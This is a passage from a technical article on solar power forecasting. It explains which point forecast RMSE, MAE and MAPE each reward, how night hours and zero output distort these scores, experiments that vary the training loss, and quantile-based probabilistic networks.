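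Changing the probability of clear sky shows another difference between the three:

| Chance that the fog clears | Lowest RMSE | Lowest MAE | Lowest MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46.4 MW | 24 MW | 24 MW |
| 49% | 51.4 MW | 24 MW | 24 MW |
| 51% | 52.6 MW | 80 MW | 24 MW |
| 76% | 66.6 MW | 80 MW | 24 MW |
| 78% | 67.7 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |

As the probability rises from 49% to 51%, the mean rises by about 1 MW, while the median jumps by 56 MW. A minor update to the weather forecast can therefore reverse an MAE-optimal forecast. In practice some intermediate outputs are possible, so the median moves over a range of probabilities instead of jumping at a single one, but it can still move fast.

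The median also stays the same as the probability changes on either side of the jump. If one forecaster thinks the fog is 55% likely to clear and another thinks it is 95% likely, both issue 80 MW and get the same MAE. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found an extreme case in daily rainfall. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. When they compared a small forecasting model with versions up to 35 times larger, a scaled form of MAE was exactly the same in at least 97% of the test periods. A desert solar plant could have a similar problem if cloud were always possible but never likely.

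A forecaster who has the whole predictive distribution can choose the point forecast afterwards. Yang and Kleissl (2023), in *Summarizing ensemble NWP forecasts for grid operators*, consider plants that have an ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions, but must submit one number. Grid operators usually announce the scoring rule in advance, and that rule determines which number to take from the ensemble. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026) averages its ensemble and judges the result by RMSE, which is a consistent pairing. Chen, Shi and colleagues' *AutoPV* (2024), a system that designs solar forecasting networks automatically, is also consistent because it uses MAE both to train and to judge them. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018) found that taking the median of each distribution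 gave a slightly lower MAE than taking the mean. Theory predicts a small gain wherever the distributions are nearly symmetric.

The choice between mean and median matters more when someone adds the forecasts for many plants. Suppose 100 such plants are so far apart that their fogs clear independently. The sum of the means is 6,320 MW, and the actual total will usually be within about 260 MW of it. The sum of the medians is 8,000 MW, which is 27% too high. The sum of the means is the mean of the total whether or not the plants share the same weather. The sum of the medians is generally not the median of the total, although it is if one bank of fog covers all the plants.

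### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE follows from the same argument that gives the quantile for pinball loss. Raise the forecast x by a tiny amount δ. If the output y turns out below x, the percentage error grows by δ/y. If y turns out above x, it shrinks by δ/y. Each possible output therefore counts in proportion to its probability divided by its size, and the expected error is lowest when the weighted total below x equals the weighted total above it. The best forecast is a median, but of a distribution in which each output has the weight

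probability of y ÷ y.

Gneiting gives this result for a continuous distribution with density f(y): the optimum is the median of the density proportional to f(y)/y.

In the noon hour, the clear outcome has a weight of 0.7/80 = 0.00875 and the foggy one 0.3/24 = 0.0125. Fog therefore has 59% of the total weight, and the weighted median is 24 MW. The best forecast for MAPE rises to 80 MW only when the chance of clear sky exceeds 80/(80 + 24), or about 77%.

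The MAPE optimum is never above the ordinary median, because the weights are larger for smaller outputs. It is lower even when the distribution is symmetric. If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80 MW, the mean and the median are both 50 MW, but the MAPE optimum is √(20 × 80) = 40 MW. If the range is 5 to 95 MW, the mean and the median are still 50 MW, but the MAPE optimum falls to about 22 MW.

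A forecast that is too low can also miss by at most 100% of the output, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Forecasting zero in every daylight hour therefore gives a MAPE of exactly 100%, and many genuine attempts to predict the output do worse. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, whose value could be arbitrarily close to zero, forecasting the true mean gave an average percentage error of about 26 million per cent, while forecasting 0.0000000001 gave 100%. No positive forecast is best in that case, because a smaller one always does better.

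Dividing the absolute error by the forecast instead of the output favors high forecasts rather than low ones. The best forecast is then the median of the distribution weighted by the output y, which is never below the ordinary median. In the same simulation, the optimist who always predicted 5 did better on this relative error than the statistician who knew the true mean.

MAPE remains popular. In three of the four surveys of business forecasters that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error. Customers understand it without explanation, and forecasters can use it to compare errors across products or plants of different sizes. Businesses also mostly forecast sales, demand and costs, which are seldom close to zero, whereas solar output is zero every night and close to zero every dawn.

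### Zero output and the usual workarounds

When output is zero, MAPE requires a division by zero and has no value. Removing the night hours leaves dawn, dusk and dark winter days, when the divisor is tiny. Grzebyk, Alcañiz and colleagues (2023), in *Individual yield nowcasting for residential PV systems*, estimated the hourly yield of 1,102 home systems in the Netherlands and Belgium. They removed the hours without sunlight, trained XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, on squared error, and compared it with several other models, including persistence:

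| Model | MAE (kWh) | RMSE (kWh) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.35 | 0.53 | 71 |
| ElasticNet (a linear model) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 11,176 |
| Random forest | 0.10 | 0.22 | 418 |
| XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.21 | 478 |

XGBoost's MAE was about 70% lower than that of persistence, but its MAPE was nearly seven times as high. The percentage errors were largest just after sunrise, just before sunset, and in December and January. The researchers attribute this to squared error, which gives most weight to large systems and sunny hours, so training does little to reduce errors of a few watt-hours at dawn. They could not train on MAPE because the absolute percentage loss lacks the second derivative that XGBoost needs, and the alternatives they built to combine absolute and relative errors did not work either.

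A stricter daytime filter keeps only the hours when the sun is above a set angle, which was 10° above the horizon in *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby, 2021). This filter depends on the time and date, so it does not change which forecast is best in the remaining hours. It does remove hard cases. Smith and colleagues found that the clear-sky index had the widest spread when the sun was below 10°.

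Filtering by measured output is riskier. If an evaluator drops every hour in which the plant produced less than 30 MW, the foggy outcome in the noon example never counts, and a forecast of 80 MW has a MAPE of zero. A forecaster who knew about this filter would therefore ignore the fog. The best-scoring forecast is then the one that is best for the hours above the threshold, and that forecast can be much too high for a user who has to deal with every hour.

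Adding a small constant ε to the divisor also avoids division by zero. *Physics-Informed State Space Models for Reliable Solar Irradiance Forecasting in Off-Grid Systems* (2026) does this when it calculates the ratio of actual to clear-sky irradiance at night. In MAPE, the constant changes the weights from 1/y to 1/(y + ε). As ε grows, the weights become more equal and the best forecast moves from the MAPE optimum towards the median. In the noon hour, the best forecast remains 24 MW until ε exceeds 18 MW, so a tiny constant doesn't correct MAPE's bias towards low forecasts. The error also depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. A forecast of 0.01 MW for a night hour with no output has an error of 1,000% if ε is 0.001 MW and 10% if ε is 0.1 MW.

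Weighted MAPE adds up the absolute errors over all hours and divides by the total output:

weighted MAPE = Σ |F − O| / Σ O.

This equals MAE divided by mean output. *Validation of GFS day-ahead solar irradiance forecasts in China* (2020) reports MAE in this way, as a percentage of average observed irradiance. Yang and colleagues do the equivalent for quantiles, dividing the average pinball loss by the total observed rain. As with division by capacity, the divisor is constant, so the forecast with the lowest weighted MAPE is the one with the lowest MAE. The three scores for the noon hour, with the mean output over many such hours at 63.2 MW, are:

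| Score | Forecast 80 MW | Forecast 63.2 MW | Forecast 24 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 70% | 63.7% | **49%** |
| Weighted MAPE | **26.6%** | 37.2% | 62.0% |
| MAE ÷ capacity | **16.8%** | 23.5% | 39.2% |

Weighted MAPE has a different best forecast from MAPE and ranks these three forecasts in the opposite order. MAPE's tilt toward low forecasts returns if an evaluator calculates weighted MAPE for each day and then averages the days, because the divisor again depends on the weather. An error of 1 MW then counts for more on a dull day than on a bright one.

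Dividing RMSE by mean output, as *Short-term forecasting of solar irradiance without local telemetry* (2019) does, likewise leaves the mean as the best forecast.

Grzebyk and colleagues also added up their hourly forecasts into daily totals, which are further from zero than hourly output around dawn. Average MAPE per system was then 23%, compared with 44% for the commercial software they were trying to improve on. Daily MAPE is easier to interpret, but overestimates in the morning can cancel underestimates in the afternoon.

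Solar Monkey, the Dutch company that supplied the data, has a metric that avoids division by measuring the share of forecasts within a fixed distance of the actual yield, such as 50 watt-hours. This metric has yet another optimum, the forecast most likely to fall within that distance. In the noon hour, a forecast of 80 MW is within 10 MW of the actual yield 70% of the time, a forecast of 24 MW 30% of the time, and the mean never.

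### Night hours in MAE and RMSE

MAE and RMSE have values at night, but including the night changes them by different amounts. Suppose a test period has n daylight hours and the evaluator adds n night hours in which both the forecast and the output are zero. The sums of the absolute and squared errors stay the same, while the number of hours doubles:

MAE with nights = Σ|F − O| / 2n = MAE by day ÷ 2

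RMSE with nights = √[Σ(F − O)² / 2n] = RMSE by day ÷ √2

If every daylight hour were like the noon hour and had a forecast of 80 MW, and day and night were equally long, including the night hours, which have zero error, would lower MAE from 16.8 to 8.4 MW and RMSE from 30.7 to 21.7 MW. More generally, if a fraction d of all hours is daylight, including the nights multiplies MAE by d and RMSE by √d. In a winter month with eight hours of daylight a day, MAE falls to 33% of its daytime value and RMSE to 58%.

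Adding the nights can raise or lower a normalised error, even though the forecast is the same. It halves mean output from 63.2 to 31.6 MW, just as it halves MAE, so MAE divided by mean output stays at 26.6%. RMSE divided by mean output rises from 48.5% to 68.6%, while RMSE divided by capacity falls from 30.7% to 21.7%.

Including night hours does not change which of two forecasts has the lower MAE or RMSE, as long as both cover the same hours and both are zero at night. Forecast skill also stays the same, because the night hours reduce the RMSE of the forecast and of the reference by the same factor. But night hours can mislead a reader who compares RMSEs from publications that treat the night differently, or who uses the ratio of RMSE to MAE to judge how much of the error comes from a few large misses. Adding as many night hours as daylight hours raises that ratio by 41%.

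### Smooth forecasts and bold forecasts

A forecast trained on squared error usually varies less than the weather does. This would be true even of a perfect model. The variance of output over a season is the sum of two parts:

variance of output = variance of the hourly means + average variance around those means.

A perfect mean forecast reproduces only the first part. The less the forecaster knows, the larger the second part and the flatter the forecasts.

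Suppose the plant has many foggy mornings and the chance of clearing by noon is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Half of the noons turn out clear, so output has a standard deviation of 28 MW. Two forecasters both know the exact chance each day. One issues the mean and the other the median:

| Daily forecast | Standard deviation of forecasts (MW) | RMSE (MW) | MAE (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
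| Mean | 16.2 | 22.9 | 18.7 |
| Median | 28 | 28 | 14 |

The mean forecasts vary 42% less than the output does. The median forecasts are always 24 or 80 MW and vary exactly as much as the output. They are exactly right on three days out of four and wrong by 56 MW on the fourth. The mean forecasts can also be wrong by as much as 56 MW, but only on a day when the outcome seemed almost impossible.

Median forecasts do not always vary more than mean forecasts. If the chance of clearing varies only between 60% and 90%, the mean moves between 57.6 and 74.4 MW, while the median is the clear-weather output of 80 MW every day.

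Real models behave in a similar way. Paletta and colleagues trained four neural network designs to predict irradiance 10 minutes ahead from photographs of the sky over an observatory in France, once with absolute error as the loss and once with squared error. The squared-error forecasts varied less. One morning with scattered clouds shows why. Smart persistence kept predicting sun just as a cloud arrived and shade just as it left, so its errors were very large. The networks predicted an intermediate irradiance, which avoided the largest errors but matched neither sun nor shade.

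Three of the four squared-error networks never predicted more than 900 W/m², although the measured irradiance sometimes exceeded 1,000. The researchers suspect that the networks underfitted, meaning they had not learned all they could from the data about very bright moments. Underfitting also keeps predictions close to the middle of the range, so the loss function may explain only part of the smoothness in such forecasts.

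Researchers sometimes deliberately combine the clear and cloudy states into one intermediate value. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach utilizing Multiband Satellite Data* (2024) estimates the probability that the sky over a site is clear and uses it to weight the clear-sky and cloudy estimates of irradiance. The result is an expected value, which suits RMSE or an estimate of total energy, but not a user who wants to know whether the sun is out.

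Sharper jumps in a forecast are useful only if they come at the right time. A forecast that predicts a drop ten minutes late is wrong twice, first when the cloud arrives and again when it leaves. All four networks tended to predict changes late. Paletta and colleagues also scored how well the forecasts matched the steepness of sudden rises and falls. The networks trained on squared error scored 2 to 9% better than those trained on absolute error, even though their forecasts were smoother.

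## Experiments that change only the training loss

In theory, training on squared error should give the lower RMSE, and training on absolute error the lower MAE. The Porto comparison fitted this pattern, but its models also differed in ways other than their training loss. A proper test requires training the same model twice on the same data, changing only the loss.

Few solar researchers have published experiments that change only the training loss, and most of those who have give a single error figure for each loss. A neural network's parameters start at random values and its training examples come in random order, so two runs with the same loss end with different errors. A difference between losses therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs.

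### A sky-image network trained with each loss

Mercier, Rahman and Sabet (2023), in *Solar Irradiance Anticipative Transformer*, forecast irradiance from five consecutive photographs of the whole sky. The first part of their network converts each photograph into a list of numbers. The second part, based on the language model GPT-2, predicts the lists for the next photographs and turns them into irradiance. The main test used photographs taken every five minutes at Chilbolton in southern England and forecast 15 minutes ahead. The researchers trained the network on MSE and then on MAE:

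| Forecast | RMSE (W/m²) | MAE (W/m²) | Skill by RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 142.58 | 73.45 | 0 |
| Network trained on MSE | 112 | 68.15 | 21.45% |
| Network trained on MAE | 116.02 | 66.41 | 18.63% |

Training on MAE raised RMSE by 3.6% and lowered MAE by 2.6%, as expected from theory. Skill calculated from MAE instead of RMSE would have risen from about 7% to 10%.

The change in RMSE is also plausible. If one network had learned the exact mean and the other the exact median, their forecasts would typically differ by √(116.02² − 112²), or about 30 W/m². That is 27% of the lower RMSE, well below the theoretical limit of one standard deviation between a mean and a median.

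The size of the gain from training on MAE is uncertain because the paper gives two MAE values for the MSE-trained network. The comparison of losses and three other tables list 68.15. A passage on persistence and a table on the parts of the training loss list 72.35 for what appears to be the same network, with the same RMSE of 112. Training on MAE lowered MAE by 2.6% relative to the first value and by 8.2% relative to the second. The 72.35 may be a copying error, since the same table also lists it for a different version of the network.

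Mercier and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, but their other experiments provide a rough comparison. Switching the loss to MAE raised RMSE by 4 W/m², more than any of the other changes to the network's design or training. Replacing the image-processing part with an older type of network raised it by 2.3 W/m², and skipping the first stage of training raised it by 1 W/m². The switch to MAE loss also lowered MAE by 1.7 W/m², but this result is less convincing because several of the other changes moved MAE by more.

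### How much repeated runs differ

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Methods for Irradiance Estimation from Sky Images* measured noise more directly. It compared ten networks at sites in California, Colorado and France. They estimated the current irradiance from a photograph, which is easier than forecasting. The standard deviation of RMSE was 0.5 to 0.7% of its average for the best network, ResNet50, and 2 to 5% for Sunset, a network designed for solar work. ResNet18 had an RMSE of 103 W/m² in Colorado, with a standard deviation of 45 W/m².

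The 3.6% increase at Chilbolton is therefore several times the noise of a stable network but within the noise of an unstable one. Repeated runs would be needed to tell which kind the Chilbolton network is.

In the benchmark, the researchers also trained ResNet50 to predict the clear-sky index with two different losses, either the squared error of the index or the squared error after converting the index to W/m². The second loss gives more weight to midday, when the same error in the index is a larger error in W/m². Both losses train the model to predict the mean, because the clear-sky irradiance is known in advance and only changes how much each photograph counts.

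| Site | RMSE, loss on the index (W/m²) | RMSE, loss in W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| California | 37.11 ± 0.21 | 37.46 ± 0.15 |
| France | 39.90 ± 0.40 | 39.88 ± 0.31 |
| Colorado | 62.23 ± 0.21 | 61.66 ± 0.10 |

The difference in California is no larger than noise. The researchers trained the standard ResNet50 on the Californian data for several separate experiments, and its average RMSE was 37.11, 37.21 and 37.59. Only the Colorado difference looks real, and it is less than 1%.

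The choice of output affected RMSE far more than the choice of loss. When ResNet50 predicted irradiance directly, its RMSE in California was 65.77 W/m². Predicting the clear-sky index instead, with the same squared-error loss in W/m² (the right-hand column), cut RMSE by 43% in California, 22% in France and 7% in Colorado. A network that predicts irradiance directly has to learn how the height of the sun affects it, while the clear-sky index accounts for most of that effect by formula.

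### Two earlier attempts

*Sequence to sequence deep learning models for solar irradiation forecasting* (Mukhoty, Maurya and Shukla, 2019) compares neural networks with gradient-boosted trees for forecasting irradiance at Kharagpur, India, 1 to 24 hours ahead. The researchers trained the models on hourly satellite data from 2000 to 2011 and tested them on the next three years. When they trained the trees on MAE, the MAE was lower but the RMSE was "very high", though they give no figures. They switched the trees to Huber loss and kept MAE for the networks.

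| Model, average over 24 horizons | Training loss | MAE (W/m²) | RMSE (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | MAE | 30.3 | 81.1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Huber | 31.3 | 79.2 |

Mukhoty and colleagues concluded that boosted trees are unsuitable for reducing MAE and RMSE at once. The training losses may explain the result just as well. The LSTM was trained on MAE and had the lower MAE, while the trees were trained on Huber loss, which is partly squared error, and had the lower RMSE. Training the LSTM on Huber loss as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

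The very high RMSE is also hard to interpret. A model that predicted the median perfectly would have an RMSE at most 41% above the lowest possible, so any larger increase must come from a poor fit. The workaround that boosting software needs for absolute error may be the cause.

The researchers preferred MAE as a metric because sensor errors and sudden weather changes can "corrupt" irradiance data, although only sensor errors are faults in the data.

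Rahman, Rahman and Haque (2021), in *Prediction of Solar Radiation Using Artificial Neural Network*, trained a small neural network on four months of weather records from a station on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They wrote that training on MAE made the predictions slightly more accurate than training on MSE, but did not give a test error for the MAE version. The only reason they could find for the improvement was a small reduction in overfitting.

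The reported loss values do not support this explanation. Under MSE, the loss was 0.0726 on the training data and 0.0995 on separate validation data, which is 37% higher. Under MAE, the figures were 0.1118 and 0.1331, which is 19% higher. But MSE is in squared units, and its square root is only 17% higher on the validation data, so the two versions overfitted by about the same amount. (The comparison is approximate because both losses include a small penalty on large parameters.) With a single run of each version and so little data, the reported gain could easily be noise.

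### Changing the loss in the last step

In *Reducing Multi-Horizon Photovoltaic Forecast Error through Tree-Anchored Expert Combination*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) change the loss only in the final step of a system that forecasts the output of two neighbouring PV systems in Nevada from 15 minutes to four hours ahead. They first trained seven neural networks and a set of boosted trees, all on absolute error, and then froze them. The final step takes a weighted average of the eight forecasts, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

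The researchers fitted these weights to data from September 2015, once by squared error and once by absolute error, and tested the results on the whole of 2016. They also compared using one set of weights for all 16 horizons with using a separate set for each. For the first 15 minutes, every version used the trees alone. MAE is a percentage of the highest output in each system's training data:

| Weights | MAE, fitted by squared error | MAE, fitted by absolute error | Reduction (95% interval) |
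|---|---|---|---|
| One set for all horizons | 2.586% | 2.542% | 0.044 (0.006 to 0.075) |
| Separate set for each horizon | 2.610% | 2.534% | 0.076 (0.046 to 0.103) |

Fitting to minimize absolute error lowered MAE by 1.7% in the first case and 2.9% in the second. On the larger system, which peaked at 134 kW, these reductions were about 60 and 100 watts.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers resampled the test year 10,000 times in blocks of 14 days, which keeps spells of similar weather together. Both intervals in the table exclude zero. After the researchers widened the intervals to allow for making four comparisons, only the interval for separate weights still excluded zero. The gain from a single set of weights also reversed in summer, when fitting by squared error gave the lower MAE.

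The intervals cover variation in the weather but not variation between training runs. To account for the second, the researchers trained each neural network from three random starting points and averaged the errors. A combination could replace the trees only if it had a lower MAE in November and December 2015. Only one combination fitted by squared error passed, a single set of weights from one of the three starts. In that run, it was slightly better than the combination fitted by absolute error. The gain from fitting by absolute error is therefore probably real on average for these two systems, but small enough for one training run to reverse it.

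This design probably understates the effect of the loss. All eight forecasts come from models trained on absolute error, so they all approximate the median. A weighted average of them always lies between the lowest and the highest, so it cannot reach the mean if the mean is outside that range.

The squared-error fit also gave more weight than the absolute-error fit to forecasts that were individually worse than the trees but whose errors partly cancelled. With a single set of weights, the members' average MAE was 0.20 percentage points above that of the trees under squared error and 0.08 points above it under absolute error. Cancellation then lowered MAE by 0.24 and 0.17 points, respectively. The weights probably differed because averaging several forecasts reduces the occasional very large miss, which squared error penalizes most heavily.

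The evidence for RMSE is weaker. An older version of the combination, fitted by squared error with a penalty that kept the weights nearly equal, had an RMSE 0.4% lower and an MAE 2.7% higher than the accepted single set of weights fitted by absolute error. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the two versions also differed in the penalty and the selection rule.

### Larger effects from the inputs

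Solar developers more often test what goes into a model than which loss trains it. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, ran more than a thousand machine-learning experiments in 2021 to build a solar forecast for Great Britain's grid operator. The ablation study in Open Climate Fix's *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2021), which adds one component at a time, concerns the inputs:

| Inputs | MAE (% of regional capacity) |
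|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 9.27 |
| Weather forecast and recent PV output | 7.74 |
| Weather forecast, recent PV output and predicted satellite images | 6.34 |

The added inputs lowered MAE by 32%, compared with 2 to 8% from changing the loss at Chilbolton and in Nevada. The model predicted a distribution made of two bell curves, which Open Climate Fix evaluated by MAE. *Forecasting regional PV power in Great Britain*, by Fulton, Bieker and colleagues, also measures how each data source affects the error of PVNet, the organisation's later model, for forecasts up to eight hours ahead.

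If the loss has a small effect, conclusions about inputs should hold whichever loss a developer uses. *RNN(p) for Power Consumption Forecasting* (2022) tested this on electricity demand in New England, using three versions of a recurrent network. The first used demand from one hour earlier, the second from one and two hours earlier, and the third from one, two and 24 hours earlier. After retraining on MAE, their RMSEs were 455, 442 and 430 MWh, each with a spread of 2 to 3 MWh, and the ranking was the same as after training on MSE. The gaps between the versions are about four times the spread, so noise is unlikely to explain the ranking. Solar output is more skewed than demand, so a solar ranking could be more sensitive to the loss.

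### A contrary result from rain forecasting

One experiment contradicts the expected trade-off, although it concerns rain rather than solar power. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, predicted rainfall over the Netherlands for the next hour from the previous 90 minutes of radar maps. They trained the same network, SmaAt-UNet, separately with MSE, with MAE, and with pinball loss at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 together. The pinball version produced three maps instead of one for each future time, and they used the 0.5 map, the median, as its point forecast.

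| Training loss | Test MSE | Test MAE | Heavy rain detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.0151 | 0.0424 | 7.3% | 75.6% |
| MAE | 0.0161 | 0.0348 | 11.1% | 68.3% |
| Pinball at three levels | 0.0138 | 0.0345 | 14.4% | 64.6% |

Heavy rain here means at least 10 mm per hour, and the last column is the share of heavy-rain predictions that were wrong.

The first two rows agree with the theory. Training on MAE gave an MSE 6.6% higher and an MAE 18% lower than training on MSE. The third row disagrees with the theory, because the median from the three-level model had an MSE 8.6% lower (an RMSE 4.4% lower) than the model trained on MSE. Its MAE was also 18.6% lower.

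A median cannot have a lower expected squared error than the true mean, so the MSE-trained network's forecasts must have differed from the true mean. This does not explain why the three-level network did better.

The researchers suggest that the upper quantiles act as an extra training signal. All three outputs share almost the whole network, so learning to predict the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles also changes the features that the median forecast uses. The MAE-trained network is a good control because training on MAE is equivalent to training on pinball loss at level 0.5 alone. Adding the two upper levels reduced MSE by 14% and MAE by 0.8%.

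Robustness to outliers alone cannot explain the result, because the MAE-trained network is equally robust and had the highest MSE of the three.

MAE and false alarms both fell while the network detected more of the heavy rain, which favours the researchers' explanation, or at least some real improvement in the network. The upper quantiles could have lowered MSE just by pulling the median forecast up towards the mean, without making the network any better at predicting rain. But that would tend to raise MAE and would probably produce more false alarms.

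The extra signal may have helped more because there was little training data. The researchers kept only cases in which at least half the map had rain in the last frame, which left 5,734 training examples from an archive of about 420,000 maps. With so few examples, a network trained on MSE depends heavily on a small number of very wet places, and an additional task can make it more stable. This is compatible with the researchers' explanation, but it suggests the benefit might shrink with more data. Training all three versions on samples of different sizes would test that.

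The three-level model also had a tuning advantage. Its loss includes a weight for the upper quantiles, which the researchers set to 0.5 after trying several values and comparing the median's MSE on validation data. In effect, they tuned this model for MSE, the metric on which it then beat the MSE-trained model. The test data came from a different year, so the tuning could not fit the test set directly, but a fairer comparison would have tuned a setting of the MSE-trained network, such as its learning rate, just as carefully.

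The researchers also trained each version five times and tested only the run with the lowest validation loss. They did this for all three losses, but picking the best run helps a loss more if its results vary more from run to run. They do not report the spread across the five runs, so it is unknown whether the 4.4% difference in RMSE exceeds chance. A difference of that size would be well outside the noise of the steadiest networks in the sky-image benchmark but within that of the least steady. The 18.6% difference in MAE is much less likely to be noise, but a median forecast should have a lower MAE than a mean forecast anyway.

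*Learning to Advect* (2026) gives a second, less detailed comparison, using a weather model trained with either MSE or a reversed Huber loss, which is linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones. The reversed Huber version had an equal or lower RMSE for the variables tested. The clearest gain was in air temperature near the ground, where errors grew more slowly after about four days. Because this loss still squares large errors, its forecasts should stay fairly close to the mean, and a small improvement in training could outweigh the remaining mismatch with RMSE. The comparison does not include the spread between runs.

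It is not yet known whether training on several quantiles would improve a solar point forecast in the same way. The researchers chose levels of 0.9 and 0.95 because rainfall is zero most of the time and occasionally very high. Solar output in mostly clear hours has a long lower tail, so the corresponding extra levels would be around 0.05 and 0.1, while output in overcast hours is distributed more like rainfall. A solar network trained on both low and high quantiles could learn from unexpectedly low and unexpectedly high output.

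## Solar forecasters trained on many quantiles

The rain network with three quantile outputs beat its counterpart trained on MSE, even when scored by MSE. Solar networks often predict many more quantiles, sometimes 51 for each future time. That many quantiles describe almost the whole predictive distribution, so the forecaster can use them to get the median for MAE and the mean for RMSE without training a second model.

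### One network with many outputs

A point-forecasting network ends in one number per future hour. A quantile network ends in K numbers, one for each level τ₁ to τ_K, and shares all its earlier layers among them. The developer adds up the pinball losses:

loss = average over all hours of Σₖ (pinball loss of output qₖ at level τₖ).

Each output appears in only one term of the summed pinball loss. If the network is flexible enough to move each output separately, the sum is lowest when every output equals its own quantile. With evenly spaced quantile levels, the sum is close to a multiple of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

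The extra outputs add little computing time because only the last layer grows. LightGBM, the gradient-boosting program that Khan and colleagues used for their quantiles in Porto, instead needs a separate set of trees for each quantile.

Quantiles near the median have the most influence on the shared layers. When a forecast is already at its true quantile, its gradient is 1 − τ with probability τ and −τ with probability 1 − τ, so the gradient's average size is 2τ(1 − τ). That is 0.5 at the median, 0.18 at level 0.9 and 0.02 at level 0.01. Half of that 0.02 comes from the one hour in a hundred when solar output falls below the forecast, so training the extreme quantiles depends on rare events.

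### Quantiles that cross

The summed loss does not force the predicted quantiles to stay in order. A network may predict 50 MW for the 0.4 quantile and 48 MW for the 0.5 quantile. This would mean a 40% chance of solar output below 50 MW and a 50% chance of output below 48 MW, which is impossible.

The simplest cure is to sort the outputs after the forecast. Sorting always lowers the summed loss, as a short calculation shows. For an output y and a forecast q, the pinball loss equals

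τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

When two forecasts cross, the value a at the lower level τ₁ is greater than the value b at the higher level τ₂. Swapping them leaves the sum of the "max" terms unchanged and reduces the sum of the remaining terms by (τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b). In the example, swapping 50 and 48 MW lowers the total loss by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 MW, whatever the plant produces. Sorting does not change the average of the quantiles, so a mean forecast calculated from that average and its RMSE stay the same, but the median can change.

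Other methods prevent crossing during training. A Bernstein quantile network, which Bremnes introduced for weather forecasts in 2020, outputs the coefficients c₀ to c_n of a polynomial that gives the quantile at every level:

q(τ) = Σⱼ cⱼ × (n choose j) × τ^j × (1 − τ)^(n−j).

If the coefficients never decrease from c₀ to c_n, neither does q(τ). The network ensures this by predicting the first coefficient and then the increase from each coefficient to the next, using an output function that keeps the increases positive. With n = 2 and coefficients of 24, 60 and 80 MW, the lowest possible output is 24 MW, the highest is 80 MW and the median is 0.25 × 24 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 56 MW. A polynomial of low degree cannot reproduce a sudden jump, such as the one between fog and clear sky in the noon hour.

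A non-crossing network adds one layer just before the outputs to make each output at least as large as the previous one. Developers can attach this layer to almost any network.

### Networks that accept any level

If a network has a fixed set of quantile outputs that doesn't include level 0.07, a user who wants that quantile must interpolate between its neighbours. In *Probabilistic Multi-Regional Solar Power Forecasting with Any-Quantile Recurrent Neural Networks*, Smyl, Pełka and Dudek (2026) made the level an input, so the trained network can predict any quantile. During training, they drew a random level for each example and applied the pinball loss at that level. They drew levels near 0 and 1 more often than levels in the middle, which partly offsets the weak gradients near 0 and 1.

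With this method, the network could still predict a lower value for a higher quantile level. Smyl and colleagues also found that the lowest and highest levels remained hard to calibrate. Splitting the levels into overlapping ranges, each with its own group of networks, reduced the pinball loss at level 0.001 by 27% but did not change the average loss over all levels.

### Fitting a distribution with a few parameters

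The main alternative to quantiles is to assume a shape for the predictive distribution and train the network to output its parameters. For a normal distribution these are a centre μ and a spread s. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the distribution gave a high probability density to the actual output. For a normal distribution, apart from a constant, it is

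ln s + (y − μ)² / (2s²).

If s is the same for every hour, minimising this loss is the same as minimising squared error. If s varies, errors count for less in hours where the network predicts more uncertainty. Because the error is squared, a single output far outside the expected range adds a very large penalty. CRPS is a common alternative because it grows only linearly with large errors.

Solar output cannot be below zero or above the plant's capacity, but a normal distribution has no limits. Researchers therefore often use a censored normal distribution, which moves the probability below zero to exactly zero and the probability above capacity to exactly capacity. Suppose the forecast for a 100 MW plant has μ = 95 MW and s = 10 MW before censoring. The censored forecast gives a 31% chance of exactly 100 MW, with a median of 95 MW and a mean of 93 MW. Censoring creates this skew only near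 the limits. On a winter day when a clear sky would give 40 MW, the forecast stays almost symmetric, even though the real distribution of output has a long lower tail.

In *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2025) fitted censored normal distributions by CRPS to forecasts for a site in southern California. The assumed shape caused problems at sunset. At eight in the evening, irradiance was usually zero but occasionally reached 50 W/m², and one of their networks had larger errors than the uncorrected weather forecast. They suggest quantile methods as a possible remedy. In *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023) forecast day-ahead irradiance at American stations. The distributions from their parametric network had one peak and were nearly symmetric, while those from their Bernstein network tended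 to be skewed. According to Horat and colleagues, the Bernstein network also had the lower CRPS.

### Taking the median and the mean from quantiles

For MAE, the forecaster reads off the output at level 0.5. For RMSE, the forecaster needs the mean, which is the area under the quantile function:

mean = ∫₀¹ q(τ) dτ.

The average of evenly spaced quantiles approximates this integral. Ten levels, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, work well because each sits in the middle of one tenth of the probability. In the noon hour, with a 0.3 chance of 24 MW and a 0.7 chance of 80 MW, the lowest three quantiles are 24 MW and the other seven are 80 MW:

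(3 × 24 + 7 × 80) / 10 = 63.2 MW.

This equals the mean exactly because the jump from 24 to 80 MW falls on a boundary between two tenths, which would rarely happen in practice.

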